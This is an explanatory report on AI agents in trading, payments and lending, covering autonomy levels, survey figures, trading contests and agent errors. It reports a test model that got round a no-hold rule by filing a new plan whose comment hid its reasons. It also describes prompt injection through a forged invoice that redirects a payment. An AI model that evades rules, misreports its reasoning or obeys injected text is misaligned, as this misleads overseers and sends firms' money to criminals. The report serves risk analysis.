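# The risks of letting AI agents trade, move money and decide on credit without human sign-off

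## What does human sign-off do in finance?

Human sign-off in finance is a person's approval of a specific trade, payment or credit decision before it takes effect. For example, a fund manager approves a share purchase, a treasurer releases a transfer to a supplier, or a credit officer signs a loan. Firms wrote these approvals into their procedures when the work was done on paper, and kept many of them when it moved to computers.

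AI agents could let firms drop these approvals. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps, call tools and carry out actions towards a set goal. Most of the agents discussed in finance rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to choose what to do next. If a firm connects such an agent to its dealing or payment systems and lets it act, the agent can place an order, move cash or grant a loan without anyone reviewing the transaction. Few firms go this far yet. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey by the UK central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that only 2% of responding firms had deployed agents with broad autonomy. An approval usually serves several purposes, and what a firm loses by dropping it depends on what those purposes were.

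### From request to completion

A fund manager wants to buy 50,000 shares of a listed company for a pension fund. She enters an order, which is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security at the best price on offer or at a limit she sets. Software at her firm checks the order against the fund's rules, for example that no single company may exceed 5% of the portfolio. A dealer then decides when and how to send the order to the market, and releases it to a broker. The broker's computers apply pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block an order if it exceeds a set size, price or risk. If the order passes, they send it to an exchange, which matches it with sell orders. Settlement, the exchange of the shares for the money, follows one business day later in the United States and two in the UK and the EU. The manager and the dealer both approve the purchase before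 the order leaves the firm, but nobody approves the individual trades that fill it, which may number in the dozens.

A company's payment to a supplier takes a different route. Say a manufacturer owes £240,000 for steel. A clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and the manager whose budget bears the cost approves it. The clerk then enters the payment on the bank's website but cannot send it. A colleague in the treasury, the department that looks after the company's cash, logs in with her own credentials, checks the account number and releases the money. Banks call this maker-checker: whoever prepares a transaction may not be the one who approves it. The bank confirms that both users have authority for the amount, screens the payee for sanctions and signs of fraud, and sends the transfer. The treasurer has a further question in mind, whether the company can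 spare the money today. That is a question about liquidity, which for a firm means the cash it holds, or can raise quickly, to meet payments as they fall due. (Traders use the same word for a market in which one can buy or sell without moving the price much.)

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £80,000 to buy an oven. A loan officer collects accounts, bank statements and proof of identity, and software fetches the bakery's credit record and turns it into a score. The next step is underwriting, in which the bank judges whether to lend, how much and on what terms. An underwriter reads the file, may ask why sales dipped in the spring, and writes a recommendation. A credit officer, who can approve loans up to a set amount, signs the recommendation or sends it to a colleague or committee with a higher limit. The owners sign the contract, and someone in operations checks the papers before paying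 out.

### What the approval does

The most obvious effect of requiring approval is delay, which gives people time to catch a mistake while it costs almost nothing to correct. A payment to a steel supplier may sit in the treasurer's queue for an hour or an afternoon. In that time, the clerk may notice a wrong account number, or the real supplier may call about a strange email. Hardly anyone designed the delay as a safeguard, and most firms would be glad to shorten it.

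Approval also adds a check by a second person, which is the main purpose of maker-checker. A clerk who typed £2,400,000 instead of £240,000 may well misread it again, but a treasurer seeing the figure for the first time is more likely to notice. A checker who sees only the maker's summary, however, will tend to repeat the maker's error. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, says in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that oversight is meaningful where people have the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene, and is otherwise nominal. The FCA's *Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, adds that reviewers are a weaker safeguard when they are overloaded or rely too readily on a model's output.

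Sign-off also verifies identity and authority. The treasurer's login and release code let the bank check that the approval comes from the treasurer and that the treasurer may move that much. A thief with only the clerk's password can prepare a payment but cannot release it. If one agent holds both sets of credentials, or if two agents running on the same model read the same forged invoice, the firm records two approvals based on something close to a single judgement. The FSB's list of controls for agents handling customers' funds includes dual authorisation above a certain value and restrictions on direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the transfer.

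A sign-off also records who approved a decision. The FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI system or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, so senior managers remain accountable even without a sign-off. But without one, no employee has read the loan file and would have to explain the decision. An employee who expects to explain a loan may also read the file more carefully.

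The hardest function of human sign-off to write down is refusal for reasons that no rule foresaw. A credit officer might refuse a bakery a loan because a supermarket with its own bakery is about to open across the street. A treasurer might stop a payment because the tone of the supplier's email seems odd, and a dealer might hold back an order because of a headline two minutes old. A preset limit stops only what its writer thought of. The same discretion leaves room for prejudice and whim, so the officer could also refuse the loan out of dislike for the bakery's owner.

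Because one click does all of this, firms have rarely had to ask which part they relied on. But the functions can be separated. A timer can hold a payment for an hour without anyone watching, and a cryptographic signature can show whose key authorised it, though neither would help in the supermarket case.

### Finance that already runs without it

Much of finance has run for years without employees approving each transaction. High-frequency trading firms use programs that send and cancel orders in less than a thousandth of a second, far faster than anyone could read them. When a customer consents to a payment by tapping a card, the bank's computers accept or refuse it in a second or two, without an employee reviewing it. Some lending decisions are also automated. The FSB reports that several banks have credit models, mostly for cards and car loans, that approve or decline new requests and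 increases in credit lines.

People in these businesses still give approval, but they approve the rule, model or limit in advance and then let it run. One large bank described in the FSB's draft uses an AI agent to spot new fraud patterns and propose rules for detecting them. The bank processes millions of payments a day, and its fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB also credits the agent with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, but doesn't separate the agent's effect from that of the bank's other measures.

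Advance approval can also be refused. Another bank described in the same draft built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing model. Tests showed that it did not do so consistently, and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

All this depends on the approved system continuing to behave as it did when someone approved it. Older models come reasonably close. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the models that screen payments for fraud or predict defaults are generally static until their developers refresh them. They perform a narrow task, such as producing a score, and the same inputs yield the same output each time. A bank that has tested such a model on 100,000 past applications knows a good deal about how it will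 treat the next one, provided that the next one resembles them. This predictability lets one approval cover many transactions, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since the model will apply a bad rule just as consistently.

### What an AI agent changes

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts financial automation into three generations, in which firms automated first rules, then predictions, then whole workflows. A fixed trading algorithm belongs to the first generation. Given an order to buy 50,000 shares by four o'clock without exceeding a tenth of the market's volume, it splits the order into smaller trades and times them by formula. An engineer can read the formula and run it on last year's prices to see what it would have done.

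An AI agent told to reduce a fund's exposure to airlines if the outlook for travel worsens has to decide which holdings count as airlines, what would show that the outlook has worsened, how much to sell and when. The FCA distinguishes genuine agents by this freedom to decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input. It also complains that vendors apply the label to older rule-based workflows with little autonomy. A firm may run all three generations together, with an agent choosing the trade and a fixed algorithm executing it.

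An agent can base its choices on free text, such as news, company filings, emails or an applicant's covering letter. This gives it an advantage over a fixed scoring formula, which can't consider a baker's explanation of why business was poor in spring. But anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can also try to change what the agent does, which security researchers call prompt injection.

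The number of systems an agent can reach also matters. Quick and colleagues describe systems that gather data from inside and outside a firm, move funds, write code and connect to other programs through a shared standard, the model context protocol. In the steel payment, the approvals happened when work passed from one person to another. An agent that works across the mailbox, the ledger and the bank's payment interface has no such handovers unless the firm puts them back.

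The agent may also act differently on the same request. An LLM draws its output from a probability distribution, so identical prompts can give different answers, and the FSB notes that small changes of wording can shift the output significantly. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the output remains sensitive to wording. The FSB gives the example of a financial institution that pairs an agent with an LLM for a short, well-defined set of operational tasks. Even there, an error by the LLM could lead the agent to duplicate a task, take steps in the wrong order or act outside its range, and the institution bars it from all financial transactions until further tests. If an agent duplicated the steel payment, it would send another £240,000.

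In lending, fairness is as much a concern as error. The FCA points out that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and a useful answer is not enough if nobody can reconstruct the basis for it. A bank can still learn something by testing an AI agent in advance, but the tests show a range of likely behaviour, whereas older models gave a fixed response, so a single approval covers less of what the agent might do.

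### Levels of autonomy

There are several stages between an agent that only advises and one that acts alone. Engineers have graded machines by autonomy for decades, a practice that the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote undersea work. Feng and colleagues proposed five levels for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), and the FCA has adopted them for retail finance. Each level is named after the role left to the human.

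| Level | Role of the human | Trading | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs every action | The manager has the agent summarise a company's results, then enters the order herself | The underwriter has the agent pull figures from the accounts, then assesses the loan himself |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts with the agent, and can take over at any point | Dealer and agent draft a selling schedule; the dealer rewrites part of it and sends some of the orders | Underwriter and agent write the credit proposal together |
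| 3 | Consultant: gives guidance while the agent leads | The agent plans how to cut a holding and asks how low a price the manager will accept | The agent prepares an offer and asks whether the bank would prefer a shorter term or more security |
| 4 | Approver: authorises the steps reserved for approval | The agent rebalances the fund and asks before any order above £1 million | The agent grants loans up to £10,000 and sends larger or doubtful ones to a credit officer |
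| 5 | Observer: monitors, and can switch the agent off | The agent trades all day within fixed limits | The agent decides every application and pays out; staff read the log |

One tool already in use sits near the bottom of this scale. The FSB describes a medium-sized bank whose "AI Approver Assistant" extracts data from small businesses' documents and drafts credit proposals to assist the bank's credit approvers. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes and extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. The approvers rated more than 70% of its content as valuable reference material.

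At level 4, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls the user an "approver", but the user need not approve every action. The agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval for a consequential action, and the user may set those conditions beforehand. One bank might require approval for every payment and another only for those above £100,000. Both are at level 4, but the second bank's agent could make a £90,000 payment without human sign-off, so the threshold is a better guide to a firm's exposure than the level.

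In Gong's notation, an agent produces a proposal, D, and the action that reaches the market is q = Λ(D; A, S). A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent may act without human intervention. S measures how well the firm can observe and control the agent, and Λ stands for the approval rules, limits and checks between proposal and action. Two agents can make similar proposals but differ sharply in how fast, and on what scale, those proposals become trades. Removing a sign-off lets more bad proposals through, even if the proposals themselves are no worse.

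At level 5 a person decides only at the start. The customer or firm grants a mandate, which records what the agent may do, within what limits and for how long, and afterwards reads the logs. Feng and colleagues leave the observer only an emergency off switch, and they list as an open question what should happen after someone presses it. A trading desk would want the answer beforehand, because switching off an agent that has bought one stock and was about to sell another to offset it leaves the firm holding the first stock without the offsetting sale.

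## How much may AI agents already do on their own?

Most financial firms that use AI agents let them advise, and very few let them trade, pay or lend without approval. Some of the most detailed figures are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, but only 105 completed the full version, with the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

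That 80% includes many uses of agents that have little to do with money. The most common agents were tools for office productivity and writing code, so an insurer whose programmers use a coding agent counts as a deployer. The Bank and the FCA therefore also asked how much the agents may do.

### Four degrees of autonomy

The survey has four categories. In the table, the firm counts are percentages of 105, and the invoice examples are only illustrations.

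| Category | Share of firms | What the agent may do | Example: a supplier's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% (about 84 firms) | Recommend, while people decide and act | Checks the invoice and suggests paying it |
| Action within predefined rules | 46% (about 48) | Carry out actions that fit rules set in advance | Pays invoices below £5,000 from suppliers on an approved list |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% (about 23) | Act alone, except that certain actions need human approval | Decides when to pay, but asks before paying a new supplier |
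| Broad autonomy | 2% (about 2) | Start and complete actions with limited human involvement in real time | Decides which suppliers to pay and when, and pays them |

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms reported agents in more than one category.

Many firms outside the 2% also let agents act without approving each action. Nearly half of all the firms have agents that act within predefined rules, and these agents can complete an action that nobody has looked at if it fits the rules. Staff approved the rules instead, much as banks have long done with card payments. The categories also overlap. If an agent pays invoices below £5,000 and asks for approval of larger ones, one firm might report that it acts within predefined rules and another that it has conditional autonomy.

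The risk of financial loss depends more on which actions the agents carry out. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% of respondents (about nine firms) let agents carry out trades, start payments or approve decisions about customers, or planned to within the coming year. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16%, or 34% with planned deployments. Most of the firms whose agents act within rules are therefore probably using them on internal work, where errors take time and work to fix but don't send money out of the firm.

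Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these figures describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and that changes in the respondents and questions weaken comparisons with 2024. The firms also assessed themselves. Only two reported broad autonomy, which is a small number to base a percentage on, and one more would have raised the share to 3%.

A count of firms also leaves out their size. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a large clearing bank, the 2% could represent much more activity than if both are small brokers.

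These findings may also become outdated quickly. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reported that foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) made up 17% of AI use cases. Two years later, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The two measures differ somewhat, but the type of model that most agents run on has clearly spread fast.

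### Why other surveys give other numbers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published a worldwide industry survey in spring 2026. It found that 52% of financial institutions are actively adopting agentic AI, according to *Scaling AI in banking*, an article by the IT services company Cognizant. Comparing this figure with the Bank of England's 80% or with the 2% is not a sound way to judge whether UK firms are ahead or behind.

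The 52% measures adoption, and a firm can adopt an agent without giving it authority over anything. Adoption also does not always mean regular use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives its usage figures for AI "at pilot stage or beyond", which counts firms testing a tool with a few employees together with firms that have rolled it out everywhere. The law firm Burges Salmon reports in *An eye on AI in financial services*, its summary of a global survey, that over half of firms were experimenting with agents but only around 21% had moved beyond a pilot. It suspects that this 21% consists mostly of fintechs (young technology-based financial companies) using products with regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in.

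Survey results also depend on which firms respond. In the Cambridge survey, 82% of fintechs used AI for customer support, compared with 67% of established firms, and firms in emerging economies reported more deployment than those in advanced ones. A survey with many fintechs will therefore show more adoption than one with many old banks, even if no individual firm behaves differently. Many of the Cambridge figures also cover all kinds of AI, not just agents. The 54% of firms that use AI to model credit risk, for example, may include some with only an ordinary scoring model.

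Surveys also differ in what they mean by "autonomy". A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the UK. But the Alliance's figure doesn't specify how much autonomy the agents have, while the UK figure covers only the broadest form. The closer UK figure is the 46% of firms whose agents act within rules, which removes most of the gap.

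Two surveys in Hong Kong gave different figures for how many financial institutions use agentic AI. The city's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), found that 30% used it and another 25% were piloting it, as the news site HK01 reports in *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. A research institute put current use at 13%, with 56% planning to use it, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The institute collected its data between January and July 2026 and the SFC in July and August, so growth may explain some of the difference. The sample probably explains more. The SFC approached 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong, and large groups tend to have the money and staff to try new tools early. If each group gave one answer, 30% would be six groups.

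The SFC also found agents in "some trading-related activities", which could mean that they place orders or that they draft notes about orders for a dealer.

Companies outside finance may be delegating more. EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government and found that 41% of their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions; 21% cited initiating financial transactions. However, initiating a payment may only mean preparing it, since under maker-checker controls a second person still has to release it. EY's question about trust is more relevant to removing sign-off. Among organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. Only 6% of organisations had those capabilities, and those that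 trust agents to make payments may not have let them do so.

### What customers can hand over

Private investors can also delegate to an agent, usually without a colleague to check the result. In May 2026, the American online broker Robinhood opened a test version of share trading by AI agents and planned to add options later. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a set price. Someone who sells options can lose far more than the price received for them, so an agent allowed to trade options can do a customer more harm than one allowed only to buy shares with the cash in the account.

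The FCA thinks agents can already search across products, manage payments and investments, and deal with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This describes what the technology can do, but not how many customers use it. Much of the activity in payments is still experimental. Legal 500 reports that applications to the FCA's AI Lab and its "supercharged sandbox", where firms can try out AI products, rose by roughly 50% in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents.

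Asking an AI model for advice is far more widespread. According to FCA figures reported by The Paypers, 80% of less experienced investors between 18 and 40 have turned to AI for help with their investments. An investor who asks a chatbot which fund to buy, and then buys it herself, still approves the trade. She may not examine the suggestion very closely, and she may not know that she has no recourse if it turns out badly, since only 40% of consumers realise this about advice from AI tools. But the chatbot cannot spend her money without her approval, whereas an agent with access to her brokerage account could.

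A customer's ability to delegate to an agent also depends on the bank. Some financial institutions have restricted third parties' automated access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), so an agent that can pay bills might not be allowed to log in.

### Which firms let agents execute?

None of these surveys names a bank, broker or fund manager that lets an AI agent trade, pay or lend without approval. The two UK firms with broadly autonomous agents are anonymous, and what those agents do is not public, so they could be doing other work, such as running a help desk.

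The firms named in press reports have kept trading decisions with people. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a *Financial Times* report of 13 November 2026, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. All four have the staff and money to build trading agents. Their restriction applies to choosing what to trade, so a firm could follow it and still let a fixed algorithm execute the trades. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged in November 2026 that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited.

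Firms also have a legal reason for caution. The FCA's Mills Review says that full autonomy seems unlikely to fit the current regulatory framework or what British society would accept, though it admits that nobody knows how far delegation will go. The SFC gives firms more freedom. HK01 reports that it wants humans to remain accountable, with clear limits on an agent's data and actions and effective ways to monitor it and intervene. But it asks for controls in proportion to an agent's authority and potential impact, and it doesn't require a person to approve every output or action. A Hong Kong broker could therefore remove sign-off from some of its agents' actions and still meet the regulator's expectations, if its other controls were good enough.

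### Are the claims of "agentic" banking inflated?

Some observers doubt that much of this is really agentic AI. In *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to be sceptical of claims of AI adoption, because there is no clear definition and no way to measure the return on investment. The FCA has also complained that vendors relabel old rule-based workflows as agents, and it now lists overstating what an AI tool can do as poor practice.

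Cognizant has an interest in selling AI to banks, but it writes that very few banks can point to anything that has changed how they operate, even though AI coverage across the banks it works with rose from roughly 10% to more than 60% in a year. It cites research by the International Data Corporation and Lenovo, which found that only four of every 33 AI pilots a company launches reach production. Cognizant's own success story is a "multinational European bank" that used AI in mortgage and commercial lending and then in financial markets, but Cognizant does not say whether the software may approve a mortgage or place a trade.

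The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* reports a March 2026 survey of 150 innovation leaders at UK banks. Of these leaders, 91% believed that agentic AI would allow entirely new ways of designing banking services, but only 31% were actively deploying AI of any type in core operations or decision-making. Between 37% and 42% still relied heavily on manual work for tasks such as standing orders and the daily posting of interest, which ordinary software could do without AI. SaaScada sells core banking systems and gains if banks feel behind, so its figures call for some caution. Even so, banks that still do these tasks by hand are some way from letting an agent manage their cash.

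The sceptics are probably right about the "agentic" label, since the available evidence suggests that software at banks described this way usually drafts, searches, writes code and sometimes completes routine internal tasks. But loose definitions can also hide autonomy, particularly in products that a firm has bought. DIGIT reports that third-party systems made up 53% of those that UK respondents rated as highly material. According to Lewis Silkin, only 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the systems they bought, against 77% for those they built themselves. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract for the highly material systems they bought. A firm in that position may not know exactly when its agent acts without asking, and an update from the vendor could change when it does so. Only around half of the firms reported continuously monitoring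 the AI systems they had in use.

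## What mistakes do AI agents make with money?

AI agents make mistakes with money, which is the main reason to require human sign-off, though sign-off also records who approved what. Firms rarely publish how often their agents make mistakes. Most of the public evidence comes from laboratory tests, trading contests and code that researchers have released, and nearly all of it concerns trading. Errors in lending are harder to count because an applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay.

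### How agents go wrong

An agent can act on false information. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three LLMs an imaginary holding of 300 shares and recent prices. In half the cases, they added an invented, unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. When given the report, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and the orders covered all or nearly all of the holding. Selling on such a report can be reasonable, and the experiment had no human traders for comparison. But the three models responded so similarly that many agents built on them could sell at the same time.

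The same researchers replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything when shown a copy of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes in 2000. One of them, Luna, did better with a 2013 tweet from a hacked news agency account and a 2023 false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held the shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually commenting that the item needed confirmation.

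Old news can mislead an agent too. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of research on trading agents, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) warn against simply pairing the latest available news item with the current price. The item may be hours old, so an agent could buy a share on good news that other traders already acted on that morning. Agents also misread correct data. Nof1, a startup that runs trading contests between AI models, describes its tests in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Its early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and said so, but several models read them in the opposite order, which would have made a falling price look like a rising one.

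Agents can also follow an instruction to the letter but miss its purpose. Nof1 temporarily barred a test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. After three holds, the model noted in its reasoning that it could not hold again. It then filed a new trading plan, with a neutral comment justifying the change, and went back to holding. This complied with the rule but hardly changed the model's behavior. The comment also differed from the model's reasoning, so a supervisor who read only the comment would not have known why the plan changed. Galletti (2026) makes a similar point about banks in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*: an unexpected action in pursuit of an assigned goal can be hard to spot in real time, and the problems can compound if the agent keeps working.

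In a task with several steps, an early mistake can spoil the later ones. In another of Nof1's tests, a small version of Qwen 3 bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take its profit after a rise of 0.5%. It recorded the target price as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. When it returned to the plan, it detected the mismatch between the percentage and the price, and held on instead of taking the profit. There are more steps when the work is divided among several agents, with analysts summarising the news, others debating the summary and a trader deciding. Wang and Saxena warn that a false but plausible item can pass through all these stages and enter the agents' stored memory, where it can influence later trades.

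An agent exceeds its authority when it does something nobody permitted, such as buying 900 shares under a limit of 600. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven trading agents and found none that enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule to sell if the price falls to a set level) outside the model. If a developer writes the 600-share limit into the prompt, the agent stays within it only if the model follows the instruction. The default stock-picking tool in ContestTrade, one of the seven, runs code written by the model directly on the operator's computer without isolating it, so an agent meant only to pick shares could alter files there. Simulated trading agents have broken rules under pressure, so a written instruction is a poor substitute for a limit that other software enforces.

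Prompt injection lets an outsider cause errors on purpose. For example, a criminal could send an invoice containing text that tells a payment agent to change the supplier's account number, and if the agent obeys, the criminal gets the money. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which injected instructions succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tests covered agents in general, and a firm's own checks may lower the rates. But a criminal can send many invoices, and even at 10.7%, roughly one in nine would work. A filter that looks for instructions also won't stop a fake headline from misleading an agent, because the headline contains no instructions.

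### How published designs handle a market shock

Wang and Saxena also rated 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents, selected from 127 papers. They gave each design full, partial or no credit on four criteria, based on the controls its paper described. No design earned full credit on any criterion.

| Criterion | What it requires | Partial credit | No credit | What the better designs offered |
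|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing turbulence | Detecting warning signs before a crash | 5 | 10 | A general reading of the market's mood, without numerical alarms |
| Reacting to a shock | Halting risky orders without waiting for the LLM | 3 | 12 | Risk agents that can object, but only by exchanging messages with the others |
| Containing losses | Automatic stop-losses and caps on exposure | 6 | 9 | Stop-loss settings, or a more cautious mode after losses |
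| Recovering | Adjusting the strategy after a crash | 7 | 8 | Gradual learning from past trades, with no step that a crash triggers |

Only three of the 15 designs (QuantAgent, TradingAgents and TradingGroup) earned partial credit on all four criteria. TradingAgents is the most widely used, and more than 100,000 people have bookmarked its code on the software-sharing site GitHub. It took over four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration, so it could have made at most four decisions during the 16-minute Emulex crash.

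A "no credit" rating means that the paper does not describe a control, and a firm that builds on the design may add one. The systems are also research prototypes, and none of the seven code releases can send an order to a broker until someone connects it. The ratings depend on judgement, since an LLM's ratings of the same papers differed from the researchers' in 53% of individual cases.

The code audit is harder to dispute because anyone can search the same files for a limit. It found that QuantAgent's released code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss described in the paper, even though QuantAgent had the strongest robustness ratings of the 15. A broker that approved QuantAgent after reading the paper would be relying on protections that the released code lacks.

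### Trading with real money

From 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six LLMs each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000. The models could bet on prices rising or falling, and could use leverage to take positions larger than the money in their accounts. They received prices and technical indicators but no news, and chose their actions every two or three minutes without human intervention. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances, from which the returns can be calculated.

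| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of the $60,000. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives a different figure for GPT-5's loss, 63%, but this doesn't change the overall result.

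Nof1 then ran a round with US technology shares. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on AI trading contests, eight models each entered four competitions with $10,000 per competition. After two weeks they had lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports an announcement by Nof1's founder that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four competitions, gaining 12% on average. So the other seven models had only two profitable results out of 28. In May 2026 Nof1 was preparing another season with web search and more data, but Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), published in late November, still describes only two seasons.

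These results are weak evidence about skill, because luck dominates over such a short period. Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe investment by how much that return varies. If a trader's true Sharpe ratio is S per year, the expected gain over T years is S√T times the typical swing due to luck. For a good trader, with a ratio of 1, the expected gain over 17 days is about a fifth of that swing. It takes four years to reach twice the swing, a common threshold for ruling out chance. And if six unskilled traders each had an independent, even chance of finishing ahead, at least one would do so 98% of the time.

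The standings can change quickly. Claude's account was up 23% on 20 October, two days into the contest, but finished down 42%. Nof1 itself lists the short period and small sample among the contest's flaws, and found that rankings varied from run to run. The 32 results in the second round are not independent, because the same eight models traded the same kind of shares in the same fortnight.

A longer contest produced a different ranking. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that each traded currencies, precious metals and a share index with $100,000 at live prices for six weeks. Qwen gained 9.9%. DeepSeek came last, losing 15.1%, though an earlier version had finished second in the first Alpha Arena. The school warns against treating the results as a definitive measure of long-term investment ability.

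The contests are more informative about the agents' habits, which show up in thousands of decisions. Given the same prompt, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418. In Nof1's early tests, agents traded so often for tiny gains that fees largely determined their results, until the company rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. The models also reacted strongly to small changes in wording, which the FSB warns LLMs can do.

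### Can published backtests be trusted?

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices to see how it would have performed. It can cover years of trading in an afternoon, a much longer period than a short contest does. But an LLM's training data may include what happened next, which can skew the results. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already learned that markets crashed that month. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

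Wang and Saxena's hoax experiment shows how much memorisation can change a model's decisions. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when it saw the false 2013 tweet in its original wording, which named Barack Obama. Most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. A backtest covering 2013 could therefore have made the model look good at spotting fake news when it had only memorised the answer.

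Xia and colleagues checked how 80 studies of trading agents reported their tests. Fifty reported splitting their data by date, which keeps later data out of the period used to build the agent. Forty-eight reported how they handled companies that later failed or left the market. Leaving those companies out makes the past look safer than it was. Transaction costs appeared in 47 studies, and 47 reported how and when simulated orders would go through. So at most 47 of the 80 studies reported all four, and possibly far fewer.

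Trading costs alone can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose an agent made 1,418 trades, each with its whole account, and gained an average of 0.05% per trade before costs. A backtest that left out costs would show a profit of about 71% before compounding. If each trade cost 0.06%, the agent would lose about 14%.

Newer studies seem to report more. In the survey's earlier group, two of 19 studies described a split by date, compared with 48 of 61 in the later group. However, Xia and colleagues searched for and coded the two groups differently, so they warn against treating the whole gap as progress. Researchers may also have taken precautions they did not report, or reported unrealistically low costs.

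A profitable backtest of an LLM agent is weak evidence that the agent will make money, particularly if the test covers events in the model's training data. A losing backtest is stronger evidence that it won't, because an agent that can't profit from events it may have memorised is unlikely to do better on new ones.

Some researchers test agents on new data so that the models can't rely on memorised data. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 LLMs for 50 days on live prices and news, with simulated portfolios of US shares and of bets on public events. A high position in LMArena, a popular ranking of general-purpose models, did not imply better trading results. *StockBench* (2025), which also guards against memorised data, found that success on written finance questions did not necessarily carry over to trading. In live tests in *When Agents Trade* (2025), the agent's design affected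 the results more than the choice of LLM. So a bank needs to test the complete agent, including its prompt, tools and memory, and can't rely on the model's reputation.

### Where agents have done well

Agents can also stick patiently to a plan. During the first Alpha Arena, Claude bought bitcoin with a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition for abandoning the trade. It then reviewed the position 443 times in just under 16 hours and held it each time, until the price reached the target and the position closed automatically. The size of the trade was less prudent, since Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin on an account worth $10,259.

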